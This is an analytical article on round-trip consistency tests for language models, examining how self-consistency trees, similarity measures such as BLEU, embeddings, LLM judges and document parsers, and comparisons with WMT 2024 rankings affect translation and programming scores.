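Even the three branches aren't fully independent, because they all start from the same paragraph. If that paragraph is unusually hard to translate, all 27 leaves will score lower. A forest is the right remedy because it adds new originals. Averaging the scores within each tree, then across trees, gives every original equal weight. With ten trees, though, a tester still has only ten independent originals per task.

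The margins that Hong and colleagues print next to their scores are standard deviations across repeated runs on the same ten original paragraphs. They measure how much the model's randomness changes the result, but not the effect of using a different set of ten paragraphs, which could be larger.

A tester also can't simply rely on the clustered formula with so little data. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. A 95% interval should contain the true score in 95% of such tests, but with few questions, intervals based on either the simple or the clustered standard error fell short. Even with 100 independent questions, the simple kind contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues simulated right-or-wrong answers, so their exact figures don't carry over to similarity scores,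 but ten roots are few enough for the same concern to apply. For clustered questions, they recommend Bayesian methods, which can model the clusters directly. Using more originals would also help. With a budget of 780 calls, a tester could replace the ten full trees with 130 chains of three round trips, each from a different paragraph. The average would be more precise, but orders and branches would be harder to compare.

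### What endpoint scoring misses

A path's score depends only on its first and last nodes, so damage that a later round trip repairs does not lower it. Such repairs happened repeatedly in the Qwen-2.5-72B tree. The original paragraph begins with recent "policy adjustments" by the European Central Bank. Of the 13 round trips through German, 12 returned "political adjustments", probably because the German word "politisch" can cover both meanings. When the model next took one of these texts through French or Spanish, it restored "policy" in seven of eight cases. The text it received no longer contained "policy adjustments", but that is the more natural phrase for a central bank.

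Of the 27 paths from the root to a leaf, 18 contained the mistake at some stage, but only 9 still had it at the end. This helps explain why leaves that ended with German scored lower, but those that began with German did not. The pattern is also error masking on a larger scale, since a later round trip hides an earlier mistake.

A more serious error in the same tree was never corrected. After a round trip through Spanish and another through French, central banks that had been "tightening" monetary policy were now "easing" it. All three leaves below that node kept the reversal, with "easing" in two and "loosening" in the third. A translator who reads only the new text has no reason to doubt it, because a central bank could plausibly do either. Endpoint scoring can detect this kind of error because it persists to the leaves, provided that the similarity function is sensitive to the change.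 The function in this experiment was barely sensitive to it, and gave the reversed text a score of 0.97.

A model can lose points on shorter paths for repairing its own mistake. Suppose it breaks a program in its first round trip and fixes it in the second. The path of length 2 from the root gets a perfect score, but both paths of length 1 get low scores, the second because the fixed program no longer behaves like the broken one it started from. Hong and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, scored slightly higher on programming at length 3 than at length 2, and they suggest that it may have corrected earlier bugs. In a tree of depth three, all the paths of length 3 start from the original at the root, so restoring it never lowers their scores.

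The opposite problem arises when a model accurately preserves a text that has already lost most of its content. In the Qwen-2.5-7B tree, 12 of the 39 round trips started from the 40-token sentence or its descendants. The results were close paraphrases of that sentence, so they would add high scores to C₁ even though almost all of the original paragraph was missing.

Comparing every node with the root would avoid both distortions. Hong and colleagues report each node's similarity to the root for the two example trees, and the French collapse is immediately visible in these scores. Calculating them requires no new calls to the model, and a tester could publish them for every tree alongside C₃.

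A bigger gap is that the intermediate texts are never scored, although each tree contains 39 of them, half of everything the model writes. Each edge is a round trip through French, German or Spanish, and a bad forward translation can still lead to a good node if the backward translation happens to make up for it. For the same reason, the tree shows which French round trip lost the paragraph, but not whether the forward or backward translation lost it. Qwen-2.5-7B may have written a very short French text, or it may have written a complete one and then translated only the end of it back. A tester who saved the French text could find out by checking its length, without knowing any French.

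## How is the similarity between two nodes scored?

Every score in a self-consistency tree depends on the similarity function. A good one penalises harmful changes but not harmless ones, though the two can look similar. Allamanis and colleagues warn that a weak similarity measure may make round-trip results arbitrary. The measures in use range from simple text comparison to programs written for a single type of document, and they produce different errors.

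### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match scores a reconstruction 1 if it is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. It never gives a wrong reconstruction a high score, but it rejects almost every good translation, as well as a program that returns b + a where the original returned a + b. Allamanis and colleagues use exact match for code edits. A model describes a change to a piece of code in English and then has to make the change given only the old code and the description. They would have preferred to use tests, but had none for these edits. Because exact match rejects correct edits that are written differently, the score is a lower bound on the share of edits that are correct.

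A more forgiving method is edit distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Hong and colleagues applied it to a paragraph about AI in healthcare after three round trips. The version from LLaMA-3.1-70B was 66 edits from the original, and the one from the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B was 215. The count doesn't reflect how much each edit changes the meaning. The smaller model's harmless change from "landscape" to "scenario" takes nine edits, while its change from "human expertise" to "human experience", which alters the meaning, takes only four.

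BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 to compare machine translations with human ones, counts shared words and phrases:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the reconstruction that also appear in the original, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. BP, a penalty for leaving things out, equals 1 if the reconstruction is at least as long as the original and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the original and c is the length of the reconstruction.

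The table applies the formula to two reconstructions of the committee sentence, ignoring punctuation. One replaces "postponed" with "put off" and "ill" with "sick". The other differs from the original only in putting the vote on Tuesday.

| Reconstruction | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, reworded | 10/13 | 8/12 | 6/11 | 5/10 | 0.61 |
| Wrong day | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 0.73 |

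The wrong sentence gets the higher score because BLEU treats a synonym the same as a factual error, and one wrong word breaks fewer matching word sequences than two harmless rewordings.

### Embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual way to compare two vectors, A and B, is the cosine of the angle between them:

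cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Hong and colleagues used this measure for their main results, with vectors from Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 model.

Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase that shares no important words with the original. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, compared "the phone is broken" with "this iphone is smashed". Counting shared words, excluding common ones such as "is", gives a similarity of 0, while an embedding model from Google gave 0.505. But the highest-scoring of their three examples, at 0.637, was "the boys love football" and "the guys love sport", although the second sentence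 doesn't say which sport. "It took too long to arrive" and "the delivery was late" are closer in meaning but scored only 0.421.

Crone and colleagues hoped that embeddings would make round-trip translation a workable way to estimate translation quality, after earlier attempts using word overlap had failed. They took about 7,000 English sentences whose German translations people had rated, and translated the German back into English with Google Translate. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.05 for BLEU and 0.11 for the best of four embedding models, so even the better measure was almost useless. On English–Chinese data, the basic Google embedding model had a higher correlation, 0.25.

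Some of the problems came from the translation system and the human ratings rather than the similarity measure. When the German system copied an English sentence instead of translating it, the back-translation matched the original and got a perfect score. The human ratings were also erratic. One German translation had lost everything except a repeated name, but its average rating was 87 out of 100. Its embedding score was far below average, as it should have been.

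The main weakness of embeddings is that one vector represents the whole text, so changing a single word in a long paragraph barely changes the vector. That is why the text that reversed the central banks' policy still scored 0.97. A wrong figure, a missing "not" or a swapped name is also a small change in wording, and may lower the score as little. Large losses are easier to detect, although the score of 0.33 for the paragraph that shrank to one sentence still seems too high.

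### Running the programs

Code allows a more direct comparison, because a tester can run it. Hong and colleagues run both programs on their 20 shared inputs, join each program's outputs into one text, and compare the two texts by embedding or BLEU. Allamanis and colleagues score the rewritten code 1 if it passes all the project's unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as intended) and 0 otherwise. Both methods ignore differences in how the code is written and can detect a one-character error that would barely change the text-based scores.

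Two programs can agree on every input tried and still not be equivalent. No general procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, and Allamanis and colleagues describe unit tests as a proxy, used because equivalence is hard to prove in practice. A solver can sometimes prove equivalence in restricted formal languages, as in the traffic-rule test, but ordinary Python is much less restricted.

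Tests can miss differences between the original multiplication function and the loop version. Suppose the model returns the loop instead of restoring the multiplication. For 3 and 4, both versions return 12, and they agree for every other pair of positive whole numbers. For 3 and −2, the original returns −6, but the loop version returns 0 because its loop never runs. This doesn't matter if the function only ever receives positive numbers, but if it sometimes receives negative ones, the model has introduced a bug that no test on positive inputs can find.

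Some simple arithmetic shows how much 20 inputs can reveal. If two programs disagree on a share d of all possible inputs, and the tester draws n inputs at random, the chance of missing the difference is

P(miss) = (1 − d)^n

With 20 random inputs, a bug that affects 10% of cases has a 12% chance of going undetected. That chance rises to 36% for a bug that affects 5% of cases and 82% for one that affects 1%. Carefully chosen inputs, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists, can do much better. In Hong and colleagues' test, the quality of the inputs depends on how well the evaluator anticipates likely mistakes.

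Existing unit tests have a related gap. Allamanis and colleagues sampled only code that the projects' tests run, but a test can run a line without checking everything the line does. For example, a function might return the right total but write a wrong entry to a log file that no test reads.

Running code can also produce false alarms. A correct but slow program can fail under Hong and colleagues' time limit. A program that returns 12.0 instead of 12 may be just as useful as the original, even though its output differs as text.

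### The same trees scored twice

Hong and colleagues calculated their scores with both embeddings and BLEU, which shows how much the choice of measure affects the result. The table gives C₃, the average similarity after three round trips, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Translation, embedding | Translation, BLEU | Programming, embedding | Programming, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 48.3 |
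| Qwen-2.5-72B | 97.2 | 57.4 | 77.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 96.4 | 57.3 | 85.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 94.7 | 53.8 | 79.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.0 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 80.3 | 25.8 | 63.4 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 71.9 | 46.9 | 83.5 | 61.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 36.6 | 60.4 | 11.7 |

In translation, good models' embedding scores fall in a narrow range. GPT-4o-mini leads Qwen-2.5-72B by 0.8 points on embeddings and 10.6 on BLEU. In a separate comparison using English and German, six models scored between 97.2 and 99.8 on embeddings and between 72.7 and 94.4 on BLEU. Small gaps in embedding scores can still be meaningful. Across repeated runs on the same paragraphs, the standard deviations for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B both rounded to 0.0 on embeddings, so the 0.8-point gap is larger than the models' own randomness. But the scale doesn't support reading a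 score of 98.0 as 98% of the content surviving, though a reader could easily make that mistake.

BLEU has the opposite problem, because it deducts points for the synonyms that each translation introduces. Between one round trip and three, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 99.2 to 98.0 by embedding similarity, but from 86.0 to 68.0 by BLEU. The 18-point BLEU drop reflects both harmless rewording and lost meaning, in unknown proportions.

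The choice of measure can also change which model scores higher. Qwen-2.5-1.5B beats LLaMA-3.1-70B at translation by 8.4 points on embedding similarity but loses by 21.1 on BLEU. This may be because the small Qwen model rewords nearly everything but keeps the general topic, while the LLaMA model usually stays close to the original wording but sometimes returns nothing usable. The two sets of translation scores have a correlation of 0.71 across the eight models in the table. Hong and colleagues found a higher average correlation, 0.89, in their separate comparison of six models on five language pairs.

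For programming, the two measures agree almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 for paths of length 1, 2 and 3. This surprised Hong and colleagues, because BLEU was designed for sentences, not the output of programs. They suggest that it works because a restored program usually gives identical outputs, gives entirely different ones, or crashes and gives none.

This explanation has a consequence that the table can test. Suppose a share q of paths end with identical outputs, which both measures score as 1, and the rest get an average score of f. Then

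C₃ = q + (1 − q) × f

For BLEU, f should be close to 0 because outputs that differ completely share few sequences, so C₃ is roughly q. For embeddings, f may be higher, but C₃ still rises linearly with q. The two sets of scores must therefore be strongly correlated, whatever the value of f.

A straight line fitted to the eight pairs of programming scores gives

embedding score ≈ 54 + 0.48 × BLEU score

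Failed programs therefore seem to get about 54 points out of 100 from embeddings. The line reaches 102 when BLEU is 100, close to the 100 expected if the explanation is right. LLaMA-3.1-8B's embedding score of 60.4 is only about 6 points above the score for complete failure. Its BLEU score of 11.7 better reflects how rarely its programs still worked, perhaps one path in eight.

The high floor probably arises because wrong outputs often look like right ones. One list of 20 numbers resembles another, even if every number is different. The "None" in the translation tree scored far lower because a single word looks nothing like a news paragraph. For programs, a tester could avoid the problem by reporting the share of inputs on which the outputs match. This share is also easier to interpret than a BLEU score or embedding similarity.

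### Judges that list errors

A language model can also act as the judge. Skorobogat and colleagues give the original English and the returned English to Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, and have it mark errors under a system called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which originated in the assessment of human and machine translation. A minor error, such as slightly awkward phrasing, costs 1 point. A major error, which significantly changes the meaning, costs 5. A critical error, such as an invented passage or a complete loss of meaning, costs 25. Subtracting these from 100 gives

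MQM = 100 − minor − 5 × major − 25 × critical

where each word stands for the number of errors of that kind. The usual pass mark is 80, and a translation below it should go to a human reviewer.

Unlike BLEU, a competent judge would deduct nothing for "put off" and would notice that Thursday had become Tuesday. But if the judge classed the wrong day as a major error, the sentence would still score 95 and pass. A text with four major errors scores exactly 80 and also passes, while one critical error is enough to fail. This pass mark may be reasonable for a long paragraph, but it is too lenient for a short notice meant only to announce a date.

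Skorobogat and colleagues report the percentage of texts that pass. To check whether their results depend on this choice, they also calculated the average MQM score and had the judge give a mark from 0 to 100 without listing errors. The models ranked in nearly the same order on all three measures, but the scores at the bottom were very different. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, got 87.2, 86.9 and 89.1. Nemotron-3-Nano, the weakest, got 5.5, −6.3 and 29.2. Its negative MQM score means that its texts lost more than 100 points on average, the equivalent of at least four critical errors.

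Although the ranking of models is stable, the choice of scale affects which kinds of text appear hardest. Abstracts from science and engineering were the second hardest of eight categories by pass rate, after informal text, but the easiest by the simple mark. A few serious terminology mistakes may be enough to fail an abstract that looks good overall.

### Parsers written for one kind of document

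Laban and colleagues wrote scoring programs for the 52 professional fields in their benchmark, DELEGATE-52. In each program, a parser extracts a document's contents in a structured form. A similarity function then compares the structured contents of two documents and gives a score from 0 to 1.

For a recipe, the parser extracts the ingredients with their quantities and units, the steps, and any tips. The score is a weighted sum:

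score = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

The ingredient score falls if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg, because the comparison treats equal quantities as the same. Reordering the ingredient list doesn't change the score either. Edit distance would penalise the change of unit more than the change of quantity, since turning "200 g" into "0.2 kg" takes four edits and turning it into "800 g" takes one.

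The weights limit how much any one error can lower the score. A recipe with every ingredient wrong would still score 0.60 if the steps and tips were intact, although Laban and colleagues say that the butter error can severely affect the overall score. If a recipe had ten equally weighted ingredients and the wrong butter got no credit, the total would fall by only 0.04, even though a cook would consider the dish ruined. A weighted sum measures how much of a document is still right, not whether anyone can use it.

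It is difficult to write a parser that accepts all the harmless variations in real documents. Where possible, Laban and colleagues used existing software, such as a chess library for game records and a calendar library for appointments. They added steps to ignore trivial differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. They also required that a document compared with itself score exactly 1, and that removing K of its N blocks lower the score to 1 − K/N or less, so a document that has lost two of its ten blocks can score at most 0.8.

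To find faults in the parsers, Laban and colleagues ran round trips with two models and inspected the results that scored below 0.1. Some of these outputs were correct but the parser had misread them, so they fixed the parser. This procedure finds parsers that are too strict, but it is less likely to find lenient ones, because an output with an undetected error gets a high score and no one inspects it. The block-removal rule helps, but it tests for missing content rather than altered content. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that errors go undetected in any part of a document that the parser doesn't capture. If a recipe parser ignored the number of servings, for instance, "serves 4" could become "serves 40" without lowering the score.

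### Would a generic measure have done as well?

The 52 parsers are a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether an off-the-shelf measure could have replaced them. They used eight generic measures to rescore 9,851 reconstructed documents, spread as evenly as possible across fields and score levels. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the documents matched the parsers' ranking. The last column is ρ², the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for.

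| Measure | How it works | ρ | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Language model judge | 0.634 | 40% |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.624 | 39% |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | Embedding | 0.602 | 36% |
| OpenAI small | Embedding | 0.567 | 32% |
| OpenAI large | Embedding | 0.553 | 31% |
| Levenshtein ratio | Edit distance | 0.530 | 28% |
| GPT 5 Nano | Language model judge | 0.526 | 28% |
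| BERTScore | Embeddings of individual words | 0.413 | 17% |

The strongest judge barely beat ROUGE-L, which is free to run, and the weaker judge did slightly worse than edit distance. OpenAI's larger embedding model did no better than its smaller one. BERTScore was at a disadvantage because it processes only the first 512 tokens, and most of the documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

These figures overstate how well the generic measures work, because many of the reconstructions were empty or cut short, and any method can recognise those. Laban and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on about 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's. On this harder set, ρ for GPT 5.4 fell to 0.474, which corresponds to 22% of the variance. The simple text measures had a ρ of about 0.40, and BERTScore had 0.284. Laban and colleagues write that generic measures capture at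 most 25% of the variance, but this is true only of the harder set. That set is probably the better guide to strong models, though, because they seldom return an empty document.

ROUGE-L and edit distance tended to score documents with harmless changes too low, while embeddings and language model judges tended to score documents too high when they looked right but contained serious errors. The second mistake is worse for a reliability test because it hides the failures that a user is also most likely to overlook.

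Laban and colleagues used the parsers' own scores as the standard, so the comparison doesn't prove that the parsers are right. If a parser missed an error that GPT 5.4 caught, the disagreement counted against GPT 5.4. Some of the gap could also come from the weights, since a judge that found the same errors as the recipe parser but gave the tips little weight would produce different scores. Human ratings of a few hundred documents would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's mistakes. GPT 5.4 also cost between $4 and $5 per 1,000 judgements, and using it throughout would have roughly doubled the experiment's budget.

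### Matching the measure to the material

The best way to compare two programs is to run both on as many varied inputs as possible and count how often their outputs match exactly. Comparing embeddings of the outputs adds nothing useful and makes failures look like partial successes. If the code can't be run, exact match on its text gives a trustworthy lower bound on agreement.

Parsers suit documents with a fixed structure, such as ledgers, calendars and recipes, where a single number can matter more than a whole paragraph. Because a parser takes so long to write, parsers make most sense for large tests. A human reader might be better for a small test of a few dozen recipes.

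Translated prose has no such structure, so a strong judge that lists specific errors is probably the best option. A person can use the list to check why a text lost points, which isn't possible with a cosine of 0.97 alone. It would take little extra work to extract the numbers, dates and names from both texts and compare them exactly, since a program can find these easily and errors in them can be serious. Embeddings are useful for a first pass over thousands of nodes, to find texts that have lost most of their content. BLEU is a reasonable choice when the wording itself has to survive, as in a quotation or a contract clause.

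A tester can interpret the scores from any similarity measure by deliberately damaging some samples and comparing them with the originals. Laban and colleagues did this for a small set of image-editing tests, using a measure that combines structure, colour and individual pixels. An identical image scored 1, a lightly blurred or compressed one scored between 0.87 and 0.97, a conversion to grey scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and random noise scored below 0.10. With text, a tester could change one number, delete one "not" or swap two names, and record how far the score falls. If a reversed instruction still scores 0.97, a model that averages 0.98 could be making such errors regularly.

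## What did the tree test find, and do its rankings agree with others?

Hong and colleagues ran their tree test on eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model built its trees from the same ten news paragraphs and ten programming problems, all written by Qwen-2.5-72B. (In a model's name, 72B means that it has 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

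All eight models came out in 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the results are more useful for judging the test than for choosing a model. The table gives the average embedding similarity, multiplied by 100, over paths of one, two and three round trips.

| Model | Translation C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | Programming C₁ | C₂ | C₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 90.6 | 84.7 | 76.5 |
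| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99.1 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 90.8 | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 97.6 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 91.1 | 88.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 97.4 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 90.3 | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.4 | 93.5 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 91.9 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 90.2 | 80.0 | 63.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 87.4 | 80.7 | 71.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 89.5 | 75.7 | 67.5 | 88.1 | 76.0 | 60.4 |

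After three round trips, larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family. The exception is Qwen-2.5-72B, which came fourth in programming, behind two smaller Qwen models. That ranking may not be meaningful, because there were only ten problems. Failed programs still get about 54 points from the embedding measure, so failing one whole problem lowers a model's score by about 4.6 points. The 8.1-point gap between Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen-2.5-32B therefore amounts to fewer than two failed problems.

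### Did the longer paths matter?

Nearly every score falls as the paths get longer, but by very different amounts. In translation, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 24.6% of its starting score (22.0 points) between one round trip and three, while Qwen-2.5-72B lost 1.9%.

For translation, the longer paths hardly changed the ranking, so one round trip would have been enough to rank these models. Their order is the same on C₁ and C₃, except that the two LLaMA models at the bottom swap places, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97.

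In programming, by contrast, all eight models have a C₁ between 85 and 92, and the correlation between C₁ and C₃ is only 0.29. Qwen-2.5-1.5B scores almost as high as Qwen-2.5-72B over one round trip, but is 13.6 points behind over three. LLaMA-3.1-70B moves from seventh place on C₁ to second on C₃. This is the best evidence in the paper for chaining round trips, although path length may not be the only reason the rankings differ. C₃ always starts from the original program, while most of the paths in C₁ start from one that the model has already rewritten, and possibly broken. Comparing every node with the root would separate the effect of path length from that of the starting program.

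LLaMA-3.1-70B is also the only model whose score rises, gaining 0.8 points between two and three programming round trips. Repaired bugs could explain the rise, but chance is probably enough. The standard deviations across repeated runs were 0.6 and 1.0, and when a different model wrote the problems, LLaMA-3.1-70B's score fell from 85.6 to 81.5 over the same step.

### The comparison with WMT 2024

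The paper has no outside check on the programming scores. For translation, it compares the tree test with results from WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers rank many systems on the same texts. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) gives these rankings, which use two automatic measures. MetricX compares a system's output with a human translation, and CometKiwi is a model that estimates quality without one. Kocmi and colleagues rescale each measure so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a number equal to the number of systems, then average the two into a score called AutoRank, where lower is better.

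Hong and colleagues gave the tree test to six language models that were also in the WMT ranking. Their results for Czech–Ukrainian were:

| Model | AutoRank | CometKiwi | C₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1.7 | 68.3 | 98.1 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 2.0 | 66.8 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-Large | 2.3 | 66.6 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | 67.7 | 96.4 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 2.6 | 66.1 | 95.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 9.1 | 42.5 | 44.9 |

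The correlation between C₃ and CometKiwi is 0.998, but it falls to 0.68 without Phi-3-Medium, a small Microsoft model. Phi scores far below the other five models, whose scores are close together. Any two measures that both place Phi far below the rest will therefore correlate strongly here, regardless of how they rank the other five.

The next table repeats this calculation for all five language pairs, using the published scores. AutoRank's signs are reversed so that a positive number always means agreement.

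| Language pair | CometKiwi, six models | CometKiwi, without Phi | AutoRank, six models | AutoRank, without Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| English–Chinese | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| English–German | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| English–Japanese | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The paper's abstract reports a correlation above 0.7 with WMT's automatic ranking, which is true for four of the five language pairs but not for English–Japanese. The main text shows only the two pairs with the highest correlations, Czech–Ukrainian and English–Chinese. The other three are in an appendix.

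Without Phi, the tree test's rankings still agree well with the WMT rankings for English–Chinese, but not for English–German. In English–German, the five remaining models all score between 98.9 and 99.8 on the tree test, and GPT-4, which ranks first of the six on both WMT measures, comes fourth.

### How much can six models prove?

A correlation over so few models is very imprecise. If the six were a random sample of models, a rough 95% interval for the English–Chinese correlation of 0.92 would run from 0.44 to 0.99. For the five-model Czech–Ukrainian correlation of 0.68, it would run from −0.50 to 0.98, which is too wide to tell whether the two measures agree at all.

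Hong and colleagues also point out that at least four of the six models usually come in the same order on both rankings. This is a weak test. If it means that some four models have the same relative order on both, two unrelated rankings of six models would pass it 29% of the time.

The WMT measures barely separate the good models either, so the disagreement isn't all due to the tree test. In Czech–Ukrainian, the top five models in the comparison have AutoRanks between 1.7 and 2.6, while the worst system got 21.0. The evidence supports the claim that the tree test can identify a model that handles a language pair very badly, but not that it can put good translators in the right order. Phi's low score is a success for the method because it didn't require a Czech or Ukrainian reference translation.

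The comparison leaves out Aya23 and Command R+, two of the eight language models whose translations Kocmi and colleagues had collected. Including them would have helped, most of all for Czech–Ukrainian, where both were close to the leading group.

The two WMT measures aren't independent confirmations, because CometKiwi makes up half of AutoRank. Neither is a human judgement. Kocmi and colleagues call their ranking preliminary, say human evaluation will supersede it, and warn that automatic measures are biased. For example, a developer may have used one of these measures to train a system, which would inflate that system's score. CometKiwi also weakens the case for the tree test somewhat. It too works without reference translations, and it scores the translation itself instead of a reconstruction, so a tester who trusts it enough to check the tree test against it could use it instead of the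 tree test.

Human ratings of the 2024 systems exist. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) presents the final WMT results, which rely on professional annotators who mark errors in the translations. Mathur, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, collected a separate set of human ratings to check whether automatic measures still work on translations by language models. A comparison with either set would be more convincing but would cover fewer models, because the organisers planned human evaluation for only three of the six in Czech–Ukrainian and four in English–Japanese.

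### Why did the LLaMA models do so badly at translation?

LLaMA-3.1-70B has a translation score of 71.9, 8.4 points below Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. Yet LLaMA-3-70B, the previous version, scored above 95 in three of the five WMT comparisons and between 87 and 89 in the other two. It also came ninth of 23 systems in WMT's own English–Spanish ranking. It would be surprising if the newer version translated ordinary news badly.

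The models could instead be failing to follow the format. Each paragraph sits inside a Python function, so a missing return line or an unescaped quotation mark can lose a good translation. This may explain the "None" in the Qwen-2.5-7B tree, which scored 0.05.

Although the paper doesn't count such failures, its scores allow a rough check. Suppose a share q of LLaMA-3.1-70B's paths worked as well as those of Qwen-2.5-72B, with a similarity of 0.97, and the rest returned nothing usable and scored 0.05. Then

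0.97q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.719

which gives q ≈ 0.73. The failed paths would get almost nothing from BLEU, the word-overlap measure, so the model's overall BLEU score of 46.9 would imply an average of about 64 on the paths that worked. That is between the scores of Qwen-2.5-72B (57.4) and GPT-4o-mini (68.0), just where a good translator should be. The same calculation for LLaMA-3.1-8B gives 68% working paths with an average BLEU of 54, about the same as Qwen-2.5-14B.

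Partial failures fit the scores less well. If the bad paths had kept a sentence or so of the text, with a similarity of about 0.3, the working paths would need an average BLEU of 75, higher than any of the eight models achieved. Total failures also fit the large variation between repeated runs on the same paragraphs, where the two LLaMA models had standard deviations of 3.2 and 3.0 and no other model's was above 0.8. And the one LLaMA-3.1-70B translation that the paper prints in full, of a paragraph about AI in healthcare, keeps every point of the original.

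LLaMA-3.1-70B's second place in programming is evidence against this, since it shows that the model can write Python that runs. Putting a long paragraph of prose inside a function may still cause problems that ordinary code does not, but confirming this would require the saved outputs.

The low English–Japanese correlation may have the same cause. LLaMA-3-70B scored 87.9 on that pair, the lowest of the six, although it ranks above Phi-3-Medium and Mistral-Large on both WMT measures. It beats Phi by 8.2 points on BLEU but trails it by 7.4 on embeddings, which is the pattern that occasional total failures would produce. Leaving out LLaMA-3-70B instead of Phi raises the correlation with CometKiwi from 0.56 to 0.83.

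Another possible explanation is that the WMT comparison penalized failing models less than the main experiment did. For pairs that include English, each tree was a single chain of 12 round trips, which contains ten paths of length 3. Only one of them starts from the original paragraph. Every path that starts after a text has collapsed compares one ruined text with another, and may get a high score. If each round trip had a 10% chance of permanently destroying the text, 27% of the length-3 paths in the main experiment would show the damage, compared with 18% in a chain of 12 round trips.

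That difference is too small to explain the gap between 71.9 and scores in the high nineties. The Czech–Ukrainian trees also had the same shape as those in the main experiment (three branches and a depth of three), and LLaMA-3-70B still scored 95.9 there. Formatting failures remain the most likely explanation.

If so, the score of 71.9 measures a kind of unreliability that matters mainly to people who want translated text inside working code. It shouldn't count as evidence that LLaMA-3.1-70B mistranslates. Mancoridis and Hitzig handled this problem better in their consistency tests. They left answers that didn't meet the format requirements out of the scores but kept them in the logs, and a separate check showed that malformed outputs were rare and did not account for their results. Tree test results could likewise include the share of nodes that failed to run, along with the average similarity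 of the nodes that ran.

### Does it matter which model writes the originals?

Hong and colleagues repeated the test on four of the models with originals written by the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. They conclude that the choice of evaluator changes the absolute scores but leaves the relative trends stable. The table shows C₃ with each evaluator, and the margins are standard deviations across runs.

| Model | Translation, 72B evaluator | Translation, 7B evaluator | Programming, 72B evaluator | Programming, 7B evaluator |
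|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 97.2 ± 0.0 | 78.2 ± 7.3 | 77.0 ± 1.9 | 79.4 ± 2.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.0 ± 0.8 | 76.8 ± 5.1 | 71.7 ± 0.4 | 72.2 ± 1.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 71.9 ± 3.2 | 30.8 ± 9.2 | 83.5 ± 1.0 | 81.5 ± 2.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.5 ± 3.0 | 61.7 ± 4.8 | 60.4 ± 1.0 | 61.0 ± 1.1 |

For programming, they are right. No score moves by more than 2.4 points, and the four models stay in the same order.

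The claim fails for translation, where LLaMA-3.1-70B drops from 71.9 to 30.8 and falls behind LLaMA-3.1-8B. The two Qwen models keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.4, much less than the variation between runs. The paper also says the agreement between evaluators is more pronounced on longer paths, but in translation the average gap between the two evaluators' scores grows from 7.1 points over one round trip to 19.8 over three.

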